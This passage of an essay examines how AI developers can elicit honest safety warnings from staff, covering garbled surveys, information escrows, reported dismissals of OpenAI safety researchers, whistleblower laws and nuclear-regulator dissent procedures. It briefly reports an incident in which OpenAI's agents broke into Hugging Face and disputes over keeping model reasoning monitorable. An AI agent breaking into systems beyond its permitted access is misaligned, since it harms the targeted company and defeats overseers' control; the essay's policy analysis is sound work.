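| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |

Building rapport before the sensitive questions did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did removing information that identified a worker's team. An employer that only promises not to record which team an answer came from may therefore get far fewer honest answers than it expects.

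The researchers could not check whether individual reports were true, and garbling also makes false complaints safer. Chassang and Zehnder saw a small but persistent number of false accusations in the laboratory. Still, false complaints would have to be very common to explain a near-quadrupling of reports. The results are harder to apply to a release decision because a red-teamer has to judge what might happen, while a harassed worker already knows what happened to her.

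Garbling also gives more accurate estimates with more employees. With 500 employees, of whom 100 are worried, the estimate will usually fall within five percentage points of the true 20%. With five employees, the computer will record at least one concern 76% of the time even if nobody is worried. It will record exactly two concerns 26% of the time if nobody is worried and 42% if one person is, so the company can't tell these cases apart. If it records one concern, the formula estimates that −7% of staff are worried.

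Changing only 5% of the "no concern" answers would make the count more accurate but protect staff less. If a fifth of staff were worried, 83% of recorded concerns would be genuine. Staff whom management already suspects also get less protection. If a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is worried, a recorded concern raises it to 86%, even with the original garbling rate.

Garbled answers from a few specialists still have some value if the company knows how reliable their evidence is. In the running example, the developer would do best to hold the release only if the computer recorded all three employees as worried. The developer would then average about +6.5 per decision, compared with +7.5 from clear and honest answers and +5 from asking nobody. But the developer couldn't ask a worried employee what she had found without first finding out which recorded concerns were real.

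### Warnings that wait for a match

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a different form of protection in *Information Escrows* (2012). An employee deposits a sealed warning with an intermediary, which passes it on only if a set number of other people deposit warnings about the same thing, so nobody has to be the first to speak. The nonprofit Callisto has used this idea to match reports from survivors of sexual assault on US campuses who name the same person.

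An escrow that passes on warnings only when at least two people file them suits the running example. A worried employee has a 45% chance of a match, meaning that at least one of her two colleagues is also worried. The developer then hears from at least two people and should hold the release. In the other 55% of cases, neither colleague is worried and the pooled risk is 2.5%, so the release should go ahead and management never learns that she objected.

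Under the same rule, a decisive finding would stay hidden if only one person had made it. The intermediary could let her send her warning alone, or could pass it to an outside expert after a deadline. It would also have to recognize when two engineers were describing the same flaw in different words, and guard against a manager who submits a fake warning to find out whether a real one is waiting.

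Full anonymity has other drawbacks. If nobody knows who made a forecast, nobody can pay the forecaster when it proves accurate. The company also can't ask which test the forecaster ran or how often the failure occurred, and it may not be able to tell whether five warnings came from five employees or one. An outside intermediary that knows the names could relay questions and make the payments, but staff would have to trust it to resist pressure from the company. Payments that appeared on the payroll could also identify the forecasters.

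### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI publicly defended dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He and Balesni had also argued inside OpenAI against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

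The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI was investigating a leak to The Information about its Astra model's design. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

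OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI was not more specific.

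The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes he was actually fired for his warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to him. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

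The public record doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, and it contains even less evidence of how the dismissals affected their colleagues. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak later said he was hearing this from the colleagues themselves. These are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented at all, but their silence doesn't show whether they were afraid.

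Colleagues can become more cautious even if they don't know who is right. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the researchers' account is true has to consider that risk before speaking. Without a detailed explanation, she also can't tell exactly what to avoid, so she may avoid even harmless conversations with outside evaluators. Clear rules would reduce this effect even if the dismissals were justified. Anthropic, for example, has told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

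In a letter on October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to say by November 13 whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

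### What the law protects before any harm occurs

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law, but a release can be legal and still dangerous. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in 2024. An employer's reason for dismissing someone is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

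| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is protected | What they can report before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen |
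| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | not passed | current and former employees and contractors | security vulnerabilities, legal violations, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |

SB 53 comes closest to protecting an employee's honest view of a coming release. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but it must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A product manager who finds the same evidence would generally have to rely on other laws. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators or reporters.

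Under SB 53, if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

The EU rules cover more people and some public disclosures, such as when there is an imminent danger. But the employee must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could report that her employer had skipped that work. Her position would be much weaker if her employer had done the work and she simply disagreed with its conclusion.

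The US *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill part of this gap by protecting staff who report a company's inadequate response to a danger, even when the company has broken no other law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November. Unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

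Until then, federal protection for private-sector AI staff depends largely on whether they can connect the danger to an existing law. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. This protection has been more useful to Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026, but the employee has to argue that the company misled investors about the danger. Legal protection can also be slow. Wilson and colleagues cite a Boeing whistleblower whose retaliation complaint took federal investigators nearly four years.

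Congress may also change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, Trahan was working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Politico, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

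Company policies can go further than the law. OpenAI's 2024 *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had dropped similar agreements in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign one. But a ban on retaliation is hard to enforce when the same company decides whether a dismissal was retaliation.

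### A formal right to dissent

Staff who are protected from punishment may still have their warnings ignored. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has procedures both for protecting staff and for answering their warnings. Under its non-concurrence process, an employee who disagrees with a document she helped prepare can attach her objections, and a manager must respond in writing before the document is final. If she disagrees with a settled position, she can file a differing professional opinion. A panel, normally of three people, including one chosen from names she proposes, reviews the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who issues a written decision that she can appeal.

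Michael Peck, formerly the senior NRC inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the second procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until the operator showed it was safe. The NRC rejected his view, then rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he first filed. He didn't change the decision, but the agency had to give technical reasons that others could examine.

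Some staff have found the internal route insufficient. In 2016, seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens, a method used mainly by outsiders, to demand repairs to an electrical weakness that affected nearly all US reactors. An NRC staff study of reprisal, completed in 2018, found that some people who had used the dissent procedures believed they had suffered for it, for example through lower performance ratings. These beliefs don't prove retaliation, but even if mistaken, they can discourage others from dissenting.

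For an AI developer, the non-concurrence process is the more useful model because it applies before a decision is final. A safety researcher could attach her own risk estimate and evidence to the release recommendation, and whoever approves the release would have to answer her in writing before doing so. A review as long as Peck's would take too long for a launch only weeks away, so the developer would need a short deadline and a rule that the release waits for the answer. The researcher would also have to sign her name, so the process would do little for people who would speak only through a garbled survey or an escrow.
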